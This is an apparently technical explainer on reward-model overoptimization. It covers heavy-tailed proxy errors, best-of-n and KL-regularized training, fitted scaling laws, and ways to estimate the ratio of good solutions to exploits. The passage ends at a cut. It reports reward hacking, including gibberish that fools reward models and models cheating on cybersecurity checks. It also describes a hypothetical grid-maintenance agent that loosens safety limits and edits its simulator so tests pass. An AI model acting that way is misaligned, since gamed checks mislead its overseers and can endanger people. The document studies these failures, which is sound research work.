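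A language model can implement any such policy, since it writes text one token at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text. If true value is light-tailed, a tiny divergence can hardly improve it, so the policy does no better than the base model despite its enormous proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Exploits remain rare, at one output in 1,000 in this example, so the damage depends on how much harm each one does.

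Other measures of divergence do reflect the change. The same policy has a chi-squared divergence of about 10^12. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that limiting the Rényi divergence keeps the gain in proxy reward finite for a broad family of heavy tails. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average amplification C from the previous section, and higher orders penalize large amplifications more. Best-of-n also keeps the gain finite at a fixed n, because it cannot make any output more than n times as likely.

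### Why independent, light-tailed errors are harmless

Kwa and colleagues also state that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the expected true value without limit.

The intuition comes from the exponential formula for the KL optimum, which multiplies an output's probability by exp(U/β), or exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). Because V and X are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V. Training therefore selects for true value as it would if there were no error, while also selecting for error. If V is normal with variance σ², its average after training is σ²/β, which grows as β shrinks. This calculation requires the optimum to exist at every β, which a normal error guarantees but an exponential error, though also light-tailed, does not.

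### Drawing at random above a high threshold

These results do not require KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues also analyze what happens as t keeps rising if a system draws a random output with U ≥ t, as a satisficer might. This is the situation that ρ(t) describes.

If the error X is heavy-tailed and independent of the true value V, and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected true value returns to its average under the base distribution as the required score t rises. The proof divides the possible values of V into four ranges. For ordinary values of V, the error has to exceed t − V, and the tail of X is so flat that this is about equally likely whatever V is. Conditioning on a high score therefore barely changes the distribution of ordinary values. The other three ranges cover very low values of V, cases where V and X are both moderately large, and values of V high enough to reach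 t with almost no error, and all three become too rare to matter.

When errors are independent and their tail falls faster than any exponential, the expected true value grows without limit as t rises. For any level c, outputs with V below c need an error at least one unit larger than outputs with V above c + 1 to reach the same total. As t rises, the larger error becomes increasingly rare relative to the smaller one, so the higher-value outputs eventually dominate.

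Suppose the true value V is standard normal and a good solution needs V to be at least 2. With standard normal errors, good solutions and worse outputs are equally common among outputs scoring close to 4, but good solutions are about 430 times as common among those scoring close to 8. With errors from the t-distribution, the ratio of good solutions to worse outputs is about 1 to 5 at a score of 4 and 1 to 12 at a score of 8. As scores rise further, it falls toward 1 to 43, the ratio for outputs drawn without looking at the score.

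Kwa and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of best-of-n. In most cases they gave true value twice the standard deviation of the error, and they increased n to 65,536. With normal errors, true value kept rising. With lognormal or t-distributed errors, it rose and then began to decline at an n of about 100 to 1,000 in five of six combinations. With errors from the Lévy distribution, which is so heavy-tailed that its variance is infinite, selection never helped noticeably.

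### Errors that depend on true value

Independence is a strong assumption, and weaker ones that sound sufficient can fail. In one counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true value is standard normal. The proxy equals true value when true value is below −1 or above 1. For the mediocre outputs in between, it adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value. But the expected true value falls back to zero as the threshold rises, because a high score is far more likely to come from an inflated mediocre output than from an excellent one. Above a threshold of 2, there is about one excellent output for every five inflated ones, and above 6 there is less than one for every million.

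In the example at the start of this section, where the ratio collapses, no error exceeds 10. The errors are therefore light-tailed by definition, but they all fall on worthless outputs, so we cannot conclude from light tails alone that a threshold is safe.

Kwa and colleagues suspect dependence of this kind in real reward models. Their measurements suggested light tails, and light-tailed independent errors should prevent overoptimization, but Gao and colleagues had observed overoptimization in practice. Kwa and colleagues favor the explanation that outputs with large errors tend to have features people dislike. They also consider that a better search might find heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

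### How likely the heavy-tailed failure is

The policies in the proof exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary KL penalty, proxy reward and divergence would more likely both grow very large, and true value could then grow too. They consider the failure more likely when a developer holds KL divergence at a fixed target. They imagine a model that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the reward and how extreme its exploits are. Making the exploits more extreme can raise the proxy reward without increasing KL divergence. Once the exploits are extreme enough, the model can lower the quality of its answers to leave more of the fixed divergence for exploits, and lose little proxy reward by doing so.

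To see whether training could produce the pattern, Kwa and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model with a KL target. They gave the model a heavy-tailed reward bonus for using the word "the". Midway through training, the model still wrote reasonable text, though it used "the" more than usual. Later it mostly repeated the word, and the proxy reward passed a billion. The bonus was artificial, and Kwa and colleagues note that clipping the reward would have prevented the result.

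Clipping caps the proxy reward, so its tail cannot be heavy. But it can introduce a new error when true value is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system, which would have no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses if its reward did not depend on their size.

### Measured tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of two open reward models in three ways.

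| Outputs scored | Reward model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens | Pythia 1.4B | Close to normal |
| The same kind of sequences | Starling 7B | Heavier than normal, otherwise ambiguous |
| 16,000 short samples from Llama 7B-chat | Starling 7B | Close to normal |
| Strings found by adversarial search | Starling 7B | Small gains at a high KL cost |

The samples from Llama are the most relevant to ordinary use, because they come from a realistic base distribution. But 16,000 samples would have an 85% chance of missing an exploit as rare as the one in Task A. Adversarial search reaches further into the tail, but the best string it found, mentioned earlier, is one the base model would almost never produce. Using that string 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Kwa and colleagues point out that they searched only a tiny part of the possible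 strings.

More recently, Zhang and colleagues also found that widely used open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But when they trained a model to attack a reward model under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became heavier than normal. Rényi penalties reduced the effect. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026), a top-ranked reward model gave average scores of −3.4 to random tokens, 17.5 to reference answers from GPT-5, and 33.6 and 43.8 to two sets of gibberish found by deliberate search. For that reward model, ρ above a score of 30 could be close to zero even though random gibberish scores badly.

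The shape of the distribution also varies between prompts. Hsu, Lei and Chen (*Best-of-Tails*, 2026) generated 1,024 answers to each of 500 prompts and estimated each prompt's tail from its highest scores. The tails ranged from light to heavy, so their method adjusts the selection rule to each prompt, relying more on the top scores when the tail is light. However, their rewards have a maximum, and they call a tail heavy when many answers score close to it. This differs from the property Kwa and colleagues study, and it could be good if those answers are correct.

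All of these tail estimates use only proxy scores, which cannot determine ρ. Cubing every score makes the tail heavier but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the top 1% contains the same good solutions and exploits as before. Finding out whether ρ rises or falls at higher scores requires checking the true value of high-scoring outputs.

Huang and colleagues also ran their best-of-n tests, described earlier for grade-school problems, on MATH, a harder set of competition-style problems. Selecting among Mistral-7B's answers in the same way lowered accuracy by 20% with the OASST reward model and raised it by 47%, 102% and 133% with the three stronger ones. The ratio among the top-scoring answers was therefore worse than average with the weakest reward model and better than average with the others.

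### The size of the outcome space

The discussion so far assumes that some good solutions remain at high scores. But in a complex environment, an agent might have so many ways to earn a high score that hardly any of them are acceptable. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study how much a designer would have to specify to prevent this in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*.

In Marklund and colleagues' model, a designer gives the agent a fixed proxy that rewards outcomes, regardless of how the agent brings them about. The agent learns how its environment works and then maximizes the proxy. They compare the value of the result with two baselines. One is the value of the best policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or the designer's preferences. The other is the value of skilfully maximizing a reward function unrelated to those preferences. They call a result catastrophic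 if its value falls below a safety threshold v between these baselines.

One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy rewards reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Many outages are protective shutdowns, so a capable agent could loosen the safety limits that trigger them, then edit the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could forbid this once someone had thought of it, but there are too many such strategies to list in advance.

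The main theorem gives the least information about true preferences, in bits, that a proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe under full maximization:

information ≥ (1/a) × [v log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b))]

Here b is slightly above the value of maximizing an unrelated reward. The attainability a is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome.

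A simplified case shows where the two factors come from. One outcome in a million is safe and has a value of 1, and the rest are unsafe and have a value of 0. The outcomes fall into a billion groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The designer doesn't know which one, so the proxy must rank a suitable outcome first in every group. For the agent to reach a safe outcome half the time, this takes about 9 bits per group, or 9 billion bits (roughly one gigabyte) in total.

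Developers train language models on more than a gigabyte of text, so these numbers alone do not make the task impossible. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome for the coding agent, including all its future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of such descriptions. But the formula does not depend on the length of a description. If half of all outcomes were safe, pointing to a safe one would take about one bit, however long its full description. The bound becomes prohibitive only if acceptable outcomes are extraordinarily rare, attainability is extraordinarily low, or both.

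### Whether rewards really are independent across outcomes

The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of any other. Taken literally, this means that learning a blackout at 3:00 is bad would not help the agent judge a blackout at 3:01.

Marklund and colleagues relax this by sorting outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same value, and different cells remain independent. The bound keeps its form, but a is now the probability of reaching at least one outcome in the cell. They argue that this may hardly help, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together, which would make a cell no easier to reach than a single outcome.

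The conclusion depends heavily on that argument. Suppose each cell contains a billion outcomes, each attainable with a probability of one in a billion. If the agent can attain either all of them or none, the requirement stays at 9 billion bits. If each is attainable independently of the others, the agent can reach at least one 63% of the time, and the requirement falls to about 14 bits. A broad category such as "the grid keeps running and nobody disables its protections" probably lies between these two cases, since an agent could achieve it in many different ways.

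Learning also carries over between categories. A person who objects to disabling one safety system will probably object to disabling others, and a reward model may learn this from a few examples. The theorem does not cover this kind of generalization, which Marklund and colleagues leave to future work. It also assumes that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. They suggest updating the proxy as the agent acts, so that the designer needs to judge only the situations that arise.

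### Why random behaviour is safe in this model

Random policies do well in the model even though random outcomes are terrible. Marklund and colleagues describe a humanoid robot that falls over and lies there when an untrained neural network controls it. A coding agent that acted at random would struggle to get a single change accepted, let alone cause a blackout, because serious harm requires competence.

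The good-to-exploit ratio depends more on the base distribution than on the number of possible outcomes. Safe outcomes may be only one in a million of those possible, and yet random behaviour may nearly always lead to one of them. Marklund and colleagues assume this gap rather than deriving it, and their examples make it plausible for an untrained system. The examples don't settle whether it holds for a language model's ordinary samples, because the model has already learned a great deal about its environment. Its developers would have to check that its ordinary behaviour is safe.

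### Why a little optimization beats none

Marklund and colleagues then limit the agent with a KL penalty. The starting point is a random choice among the best uninformed policies, and a parameter λ, equivalent to 1/β, sets how hard the agent optimizes. They prove that however little information the designer is allowed to communicate, some proxy and some λ above zero make the agent do better than the starting point. This result, which they call Goldilocks' law, requires only that some of the starting policies are sometimes better than others.

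Differentiating the KL optimum at λ = 0 shows why such a result holds. When λ is very small, the change in expected true value is approximately

λ × Cov(proxy reward, true value)

where the covariance is over the base distribution. Any proxy that tends to be higher for better policies therefore helps at first, even if its highest-scoring policies are disastrous.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, but not that a particular developer has one, and it does not show how large the gain is. The three-class model gives a more concrete condition. In this model, ordinary outputs have a score and a value of 0, good solutions have a score and a value of 1, and exploits score s and do harm c. When good solutions and exploits are both rare, the covariance is positive only if ρ is greater than about s × c. For exploits that score 3 and do harm of 5, that threshold is about 15. Even the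 gentlest KL-regularized optimization is therefore worse than none in Task B, where ρ is 10, while the first steps help in Task A, where ρ is 1,000.

### Whether more capable models face a better ratio

Early evidence suggested that optimizing a flawed reward turns out worse when the agent is more capable. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of varying capability on deliberately flawed rewards. The more capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward, and in some cases true reward dropped suddenly once capability passed a certain level. But these agents were maximizing the proxy, so greater capability also helped them reach higher scores. The results therefore don't separate the effect of a higher threshold from any change in the ratio at a given threshold. The theory of Marklund and colleagues has the same limitation,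 because it defines capability as knowing how to maximize the proxy.

The effect of greater capability on mild optimization depends on how it changes the base distribution. In the example where exploits score 10, a better model might raise the average quality of honest outputs from 0 to 1. If exploits stay at one in 100,000, ρ above a score of 4 rises from 3 to 135. But the better model may also be better at finding exploits. Honest outputs above 4 have become about 43 times as common, so ρ rises only if exploits become less than 43 times as common. If exploits become 100 times as common, ρ falls to 1.3.

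Evidence from programming is mixed. The stronger models that Stroebl and colleagues tested had a better ratio, probably because most of the wrong programs that passed contained ordinary mistakes, which become rarer with skill. But other exploits require skill. A much weaker model could hardly have built the lookup table that stood in for a C compiler.

The ratio ρ also depends on how difficult the task is. When a model can solve a task honestly on nearly every attempt, few attempts can be exploits, so ρ is high. On a task just beyond the model's abilities, good solutions are rare while a flaw in the tests may be easy to find, so ρ can be low. A high ratio measured on tasks the model has mastered may therefore not hold on harder ones, where optimization would be most useful.

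## What overoptimization experiments show about the ratio

Proxy scores alone are not enough to determine the good-to-exploit ratio ρ at high scores. Overoptimization experiments also measure how a gold reward, which stands in for true value, changes as optimization increases. The point where the gold reward stops rising gives some information about ρ, but less than it seems to at first.

### A reward model in place of people

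In experiments published in 2022, Gao and colleagues used a model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward. They sampled pairs of answers from a language model and used the gold model to label the better answer in each pair. They kept 10% of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy. They used best-of-n sampling with up to 60,000 samples, and reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. They scored the results with the gold model, on a scale where the unoptimized model averages 0 and the standard deviation is 1.

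In this setting, an exploit is an answer that the proxy scores highly but the gold model does not. If the gold model is an acceptable definition of true value, researchers can easily measure true value at any amount of optimization.

### Two fitted laws

Gao and colleagues measured optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-n, the gold reward followed

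R = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method and proxy. β sets how quickly further optimization erodes the initial gain, and is not the strength of a KL penalty.

For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it is α²/(4β) and the KL divergence is α²/(4β²). The gain falls to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β ln d, so the gold reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it is β × exp(α/β − 1). The gain falls to zero when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

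Theory gives a reason to expect gains to depend on the square root of KL divergence. Aminian and colleagues note that if rewards lie between 0 and R_max, expected true reward can rise by at most R_max × √(KL/2). The reinforcement learning law exceeds this limit very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite, and Gao and colleagues say that the law probably does not hold there.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and the law then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

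"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also discusses why the gold reward declines. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, a fixed share of every gain in proxy reward would be real, so the gold reward would never fall. If the noise and the gold reward had equal variances, that share would be half. The paper suggests that such noise lowers α, and that the β term arises mainly because optimization moves answers away from those the proxy learned from. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better, which is true of ordinary answers but not of extremely long ones.

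### Proxy size, data and retraining

Larger proxies allowed more optimization before the gold reward declined. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same and β fell, which can move the peak a long way. For example, if α/β is 2, the peak is at 7.4 nats. Lowering β by 20% moves it to 20 nats and raises the peak gold reward by about a third.

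More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many distinct comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones did not.

The size of the model being optimized mattered less. The 6-billion-parameter model gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter model because it started with a higher gold reward, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. In best-of-n sampling, n determines the KL divergence, so the peaks also came at almost the same n. The proxy therefore became unreliable at about the same rank among each model's answers.

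Developers can also collect new comparisons and retrain the proxy during optimization. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that each new proxy has the same α and β and that distances add up. Covering the distance d in k equal stages then gives

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

Under these assumptions, the peak is four times as far away and four times as high with four stages. Gao and colleagues did not test the formula, and they expect it to fail when k is too large.

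### Reading the ratio from the peak

With m(u) for the average true value of outputs at proxy rank u, the expected true value under best-of-n is, as explained earlier,

V(n) = ∫ m(u) × n × u^(n−1) du

An experiment measures V(n), from which we want to infer m(u). Increasing n slightly makes outputs in roughly the top 1/n more likely and all others less likely. At a peak n*, the effects of these changes on V cancel, so the top 1/n* of outputs are worth no more, in a suitably weighted average, than the outputs below them. A peak at n = 240 therefore indicates a problem somewhere in the top 1 in 240.

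In the three-class model with exploits on top, the best n is about ln(1 + ρ)/g, as derived earlier. Solving for the ratio gives

ρ = exp(g × n*) − 1

If one output in 100 is a good solution, a peak at 240 implies a ratio of about 10, as in Task B, and a peak at 691 implies about 1,000, as in Task A.

The exploits can be much rarer than 1/n*. In Task A they make up only the top 1 in 100,000, although the curve peaks at 691 samples. By then nearly every batch contains a good solution, so drawing more samples has almost no benefit, and even a very small risk can turn the curve downwards.

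### How errors affect the estimate

The values of n* that give ratios of 10 and 1,000 differ by less than a factor of three, so small errors matter. The formula depends only on the product of g and n*, and the table shows what happens when a developer gets it wrong.

| Estimate of g × n* | Estimated ρ, true value 10 | Estimated ρ, true value 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the true value | 2.3 | 31 |
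| 20% too low | 5.8 | 250 |
| Correct | 10 | 1,000 |
| 20% too high | 17 | 4,000 |
| Twice the true value | 120 | 1,000,000 |

The peak is also hard to locate that precisely because the curve is flat around it. In Task A, the success rate is 99.06% at n = 553, 99.22% at n = 691 and 99.15% at n = 829. Measuring each rate with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points would take about 30,000 independently checked outputs.

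Fitting a smooth law to the whole curve uses more of the data, but the estimated peak is still sensitive to small errors in the fitted coefficients. Suppose a fit of the best-of-n law gives α = 1 and β = 0.2, which puts the peak at n = 1,400. If β is actually 0.18, the peak is at n = 6,100. With g at one in 1,000, the ratio is about 3 if β is 0.2 and about 450 if β is 0.18.

### When the formula does not apply

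The formula can fail badly when applied to a real peak. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), a verifier with 6 billion parameters chose among a model's solutions to each problem. Accuracy rose up to 400 solutions per problem and then fell, which the paper attributes to solutions that fool the verifier. With n* = 400, the formula gives a ratio of 6 if g is 0.5%, 54 if g is 1% and about 3,000 if g is 2%. If the model solved every problem on a fifth of its attempts, the formula would give a ratio of more than 10^34.

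That last figure is absurd because real problems differ in difficulty. On an easy problem, a few samples include a correct solution, and more samples change little until exploits appear. The average keeps rising up to 400 samples because of the hard problems, where g is much smaller than average. A developer would need to know g for those problems, not for the whole set.

Averaging can hide a bad ratio even if g is the same everywhere. If half of a developer's tasks resemble Task A and half resemble Task B, the combined curve peaks at about n = 320. The formula then gives a ratio of 23, more than twice the actual ratio on the worse half.

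The formula also assumes that exploits outscore good solutions. If they score the same, the curve has no peak, yet one in eleven accepted outputs in Task B is still an exploit. A curve that doesn't decline is therefore not evidence of a high ratio.

The measured curves also differ in shape from those of the three-class model. Under the law that Gao and colleagues fitted, a curve that peaks at n = 240 keeps 88% of its peak gain at n = 10,000, whereas Task B, which peaks at the same n, has practically no good solutions left by that point. Real answers apparently get worse gradually towards the top of the proxy's ranking instead of changing abruptly from good to worthless. If so, the ratio depends heavily on how low an answer's gold reward must be for it to count as an exploit.

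A developer can still use the peak as a warning that the top 1/n* needs checking. In the experiments with the math verifier, letting several high-ranked solutions vote on the final answer also helped, and with 100 solutions, a vote among the top three to five worked best. Like a quantilizer, this method does not rely entirely on the top-ranked output.

### How much optimization the data can support

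Gao and colleagues found that data mattered but had no simple law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the largest achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The smaller of the KL budget and log M limits the gain. If the KL budget is smaller, the policy cannot move far enough to use the information in the comparisons. If log M is smaller, the comparisons cannot reliably guide the extra divergence.

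Their theoretical model treats the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A new prompt makes a fraction p of all answers relevant. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The developer has no information about any other answer, so choosing one gains nothing on average. Even with perfect knowledge of the 2pM answers, the best of them would on average be only a limited distance above the mean. The exact bound on the gain is

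σ√(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The returns to data therefore diminish quickly. If p is 1% and K is not the limiting factor, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the bound from 2.3 to 4.2 standard deviations. Another 500-fold increase raises it only to 5.5. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable set of comparisons can achieve this rate of growth, up to constants, even if the labels are noisy.

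They tested the prediction with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 test prompts, they generated 8,192 answers and found the n, up to 8,192, with the highest average gold reward. The next table shows how well four formulas fit these peaks for the smallest proxy, where an R² of 1 is a perfect fit.

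| Growth of the peak gain with M | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

Growth is clearly much slower than √M. The evidence for √(log M) over log M is weaker, because the two formulas have almost the same shape over this range of M. Statistical tests favored √(log M) for the two larger proxies trained on noiseless labels, but not for the smallest. When the researchers added noise by changing about a third of the labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better.

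Aouad and colleagues increased the number of comparisons, M, by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The result may therefore reflect the variety of prompts as much as the amount of data.

They advise developers to let the KL budget grow in proportion to log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p stands for how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. A smaller budget gives up achievable gains, and a larger one risks overoptimization. Best-of-n has a divergence of about ln n − 1, so a developer with twice as many comparisons could use about twice as many samples. The rule does not give the right n for a first dataset, because nobody knows p.

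The theory does not explain overoptimization itself. In the model's positive result, the proxy equals the expected gold reward given the data, so raising the budget above log M brings no gain but does no harm. The warning about larger budgets relies on real proxies having errors that this ideal proxy lacks.

The rule can imply different values of ρ, depending on what else changes. If the best n doubles and g stays at 1%, the ratio rises from 10 to 120 under the three-class model's formula. But if better data makes the proxy reliable up to a higher score, where both good solutions and exploits are half as common, the best n also doubles and the ratio at that score is still 10. Measuring only the peak cannot distinguish these cases.

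### Training directly on comparisons

Overoptimization can occur without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues studied direct preference optimization (DPO) and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, each size at seven strengths of KL regularization. Instead of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

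All three methods showed the familiar rise and fall in model quality as optimization continued. With weak regularization, models often performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization with IPO. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem.

The reinforcement learning law from Gao and colleagues fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well, so the shape of a curve is weak evidence about which process produced it.

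The cause may also differ. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers and two comparisons that rank the first two in opposite orders. The DPO loss is as low for a model that always gives the third answer as for one that alternates evenly between the first two, because the comparisons contain no information about the third. In a small simulated environment, all three methods gave substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

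Unlike best-of-n, DPO on a fixed dataset has no built-in limit on amplification. It can raise the probability of an answer that nobody has sampled or scored, so the exploit density of the base distribution predicts DPO's risk less well than it predicts best-of-n's.

### Exploits that fool the gold model

The experiment counts exploits as good solutions if the gold model overrates them as the proxy does. If the gold model in Task B overrates 90% of the exploits, the measured exploit density falls from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, and the measured ratio rises from 10 to 109. If it overrates all of them, the gold reward never declines.

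An example from Gao and colleagues shows that a gold model can be wrong. The question was what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 samples was "A sponge", the standard answer to the riddle, and the gold model scored it 0.48. The best of 30,000 samples was a confused statement about potholes damaging passers-by, and the gold model scored it 0.55. More optimization raised the gold reward here but made the answer worse. Results for one question are very noisy, so this does not show that the averages are wrong.

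Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a possible weakness of their design. Their gold model and proxies shared the GPT-3 architecture. Using models from different families may reduce the correlation but does not eliminate it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model was rewarded with the average score from four evaluators, three of them from other developers. It still learned to exploit the score, apparently with strategies that worked on several evaluators at once.

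*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that conclusions can depend on the choice of gold model. The study was on creative writing, and its judges were language models that compared pairs of stories. The gold judge had 32 billion parameters and learned from Reddit votes on stories. The proxies had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some gave a verdict immediately, and others reasoned in writing first. The policy learned from the proxies' verdicts on fresh pairs of its own stories.

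The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the immediate judges did on a fixed set of human-written stories. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with the immediate judges reached a higher peak gold rating. Training against a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy also gave better results than training against a later version of the same judge with 82.3%. Accuracy on ordinary outputs is thus a poor guide to how many exploits a policy will find.

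The gold judge was an immediate judge from the same model family, so it may have shared preferences with the proxies that appeared to do better. To check this, Raychev and colleagues had a different, larger model compare the two kinds of policy in two of the settings. It preferred the stories from the immediate-judge policies in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to chance. In one setting, 94% of the policy's stories at its peak gold rating began with the same line. Few readers would consider such repetition good creative writing, but a judge that compares two stories at a time cannot penalize it.

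### Rare harm in an average

A gold reward curve plots an average, which can hide a rare disaster. Best-of-100 returns an exploit in Task A about once in 1,000 times. If the gold model scores an exploit 3 standard deviations below a good solution, these exploits lower the average by 0.003 standard deviations, which is too little to see in any published curve. But if each exploit does as much harm as 10,000 good solutions do good, the expected harm per output is about 10 times the benefit of a good solution, so it outweighs any possible benefit.

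Reward models trained on comparisons are poorly suited to measuring such harm. In Gao and colleagues' design, the gold model only marks which of two answers is better, so a slightly worse answer and a catastrophic one get the same label when each loses to a good answer. The proxy can learn how bad an answer is only from comparisons with other bad answers, and catastrophic answers may never appear in the data.

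The number of prompts also limits which exploits an experiment can find. Aouad and colleagues scored about a million answers, enough to include about 10 exploits if they were as common as in Task A, but all the answers came from 128 prompts. If an exploit is available on only one prompt in 1,000, there is an 88% chance that none of the 128 prompts allows it, however many answers the researchers generate.

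### From best-of-n to reinforcement learning

Best-of-n experiments are much cheaper than training runs, so a developer might measure the peak with best-of-n and then limit training to the same KL divergence. In an idealized case, this would work. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, replace rewards with ranks between 0 and 1 and show that the KL-regularized optimum has an expected true value of

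∫ m(u) × exp(u/β) du / (β(exp(1/β) − 1))

where β is again the strength of the KL penalty. When β is small, these weights are almost the same as those of best-of-n with n = 1/β. The same errors in the top-ranked outputs would then produce nearly the same rise and fall with both methods.

The formula shows that the size of the errors matters as well as their position. If the proxy reverses the order of the best 10% of outputs but ranks everything else correctly, strong optimization ends with an output at the 90th percentile of true value, which is a small loss. If the 10% of outputs that the proxy ranks highest were worthless exploits instead, strong optimization would end with nothing of value.

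Accuracy at the top also mattered in their training experiments. They gave a language model a written grading rubric for each prompt and refined the rubrics by asking another model what distinguished two strong answers. On medical questions, the model trained with the original rubrics won 21.7% of comparisons against a stronger model. Refining the rubrics with one pair of good answers raised this to 22.4%, with one pair of excellent answers to 26.5%, and with four varied pairs of excellent answers to 34.4%. The model that wrote the rubrics was also the final judge, so these results share the weakness of other gold-model experiments.

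Actual training differs from the idealized case. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimize. Some changes during training increase the divergence without affecting either reward. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. They concluded that researchers should not use KL divergence to compare how much different methods optimize.

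Applying the best-of-n limit to training would therefore often be too cautious for the average outcome, but it can be far too permissive for rare exploits. Best-of-100 diverges from the base distribution by at most 3.6 nats and returns an exploit in Task A at most 0.1% of the time. The general bound derived earlier allows a policy within 3.6 nats to return exploits up to 37% of the time. A policy approaches that rate only if the exploits earn a very large reward, but the result of a best-of-n experiment doesn't depend on the size of rewards, so it cannot rule out a rate that high.

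Aouad and colleagues found the same growth with data when they replaced best-of-n with exponential reweighting of the 8,192 answers. This imitates the ideal result of KL-regularized training, but it can only choose among answers the base model already produced. They did not train a policy, but they name doing so as a next step.

A proxy that works well for best-of-n may not work well for reinforcement learning. According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), a proxy that ranks every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but it can do worse in reinforcement learning than a less accurate proxy. This is because only reinforcement learning depends on how far apart the scores are. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models with quite different benchmark scores gave similar results in reinforcement learning. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the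 policy started from different base models, even for some of the highest-scoring reward models.

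## Measuring the ratio by sampling and checking

Overoptimization curves give only a rough, indirect estimate of the good-to-exploit ratio ρ. A developer who has a stricter check than the proxy can estimate ρ directly by sampling from the base distribution and counting the good solutions and the exploits.

### Checking the same samples twice

The developer first fixes everything that determines the base distribution, including the model, prompt, tools and sampling settings. The next step is to draw N independent outputs, score each with the proxy, and keep those that reach the threshold. Finally, the developer applies a stricter check to the outputs that remain. This could be a set of hidden tests, a version of the proxy with its known flaws patched, or an expert's review. If a outputs pass both checks and b outputs pass only the proxy, the estimates are

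g ≈ a/N, e ≈ b/N, ρ ≈ a/b

Outputs below the threshold don't need the stricter check, since they are neither good solutions nor exploits.

In Task B, one output in 100 is a good solution and one in 1,000 is an exploit, so 10,000 draws yield about 110 high-scoring outputs, of which about 10 are exploits. The estimate of ρ is about 10, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 5 to 20.

Kouremetis's audit of cybersecurity tasks, described earlier, has this form. Under the baseline prompt, models passed the automatic check in 41.5% of runs on average, but passed without cheating in only 26.1%. The exploit density, the share of runs that passed with cheating, was therefore about 15%. Models cheated in 33% of runs, so more than half of the runs with cheating failed anyway. A model's cheating rate can therefore be much higher than its exploit density.

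### How many samples it takes

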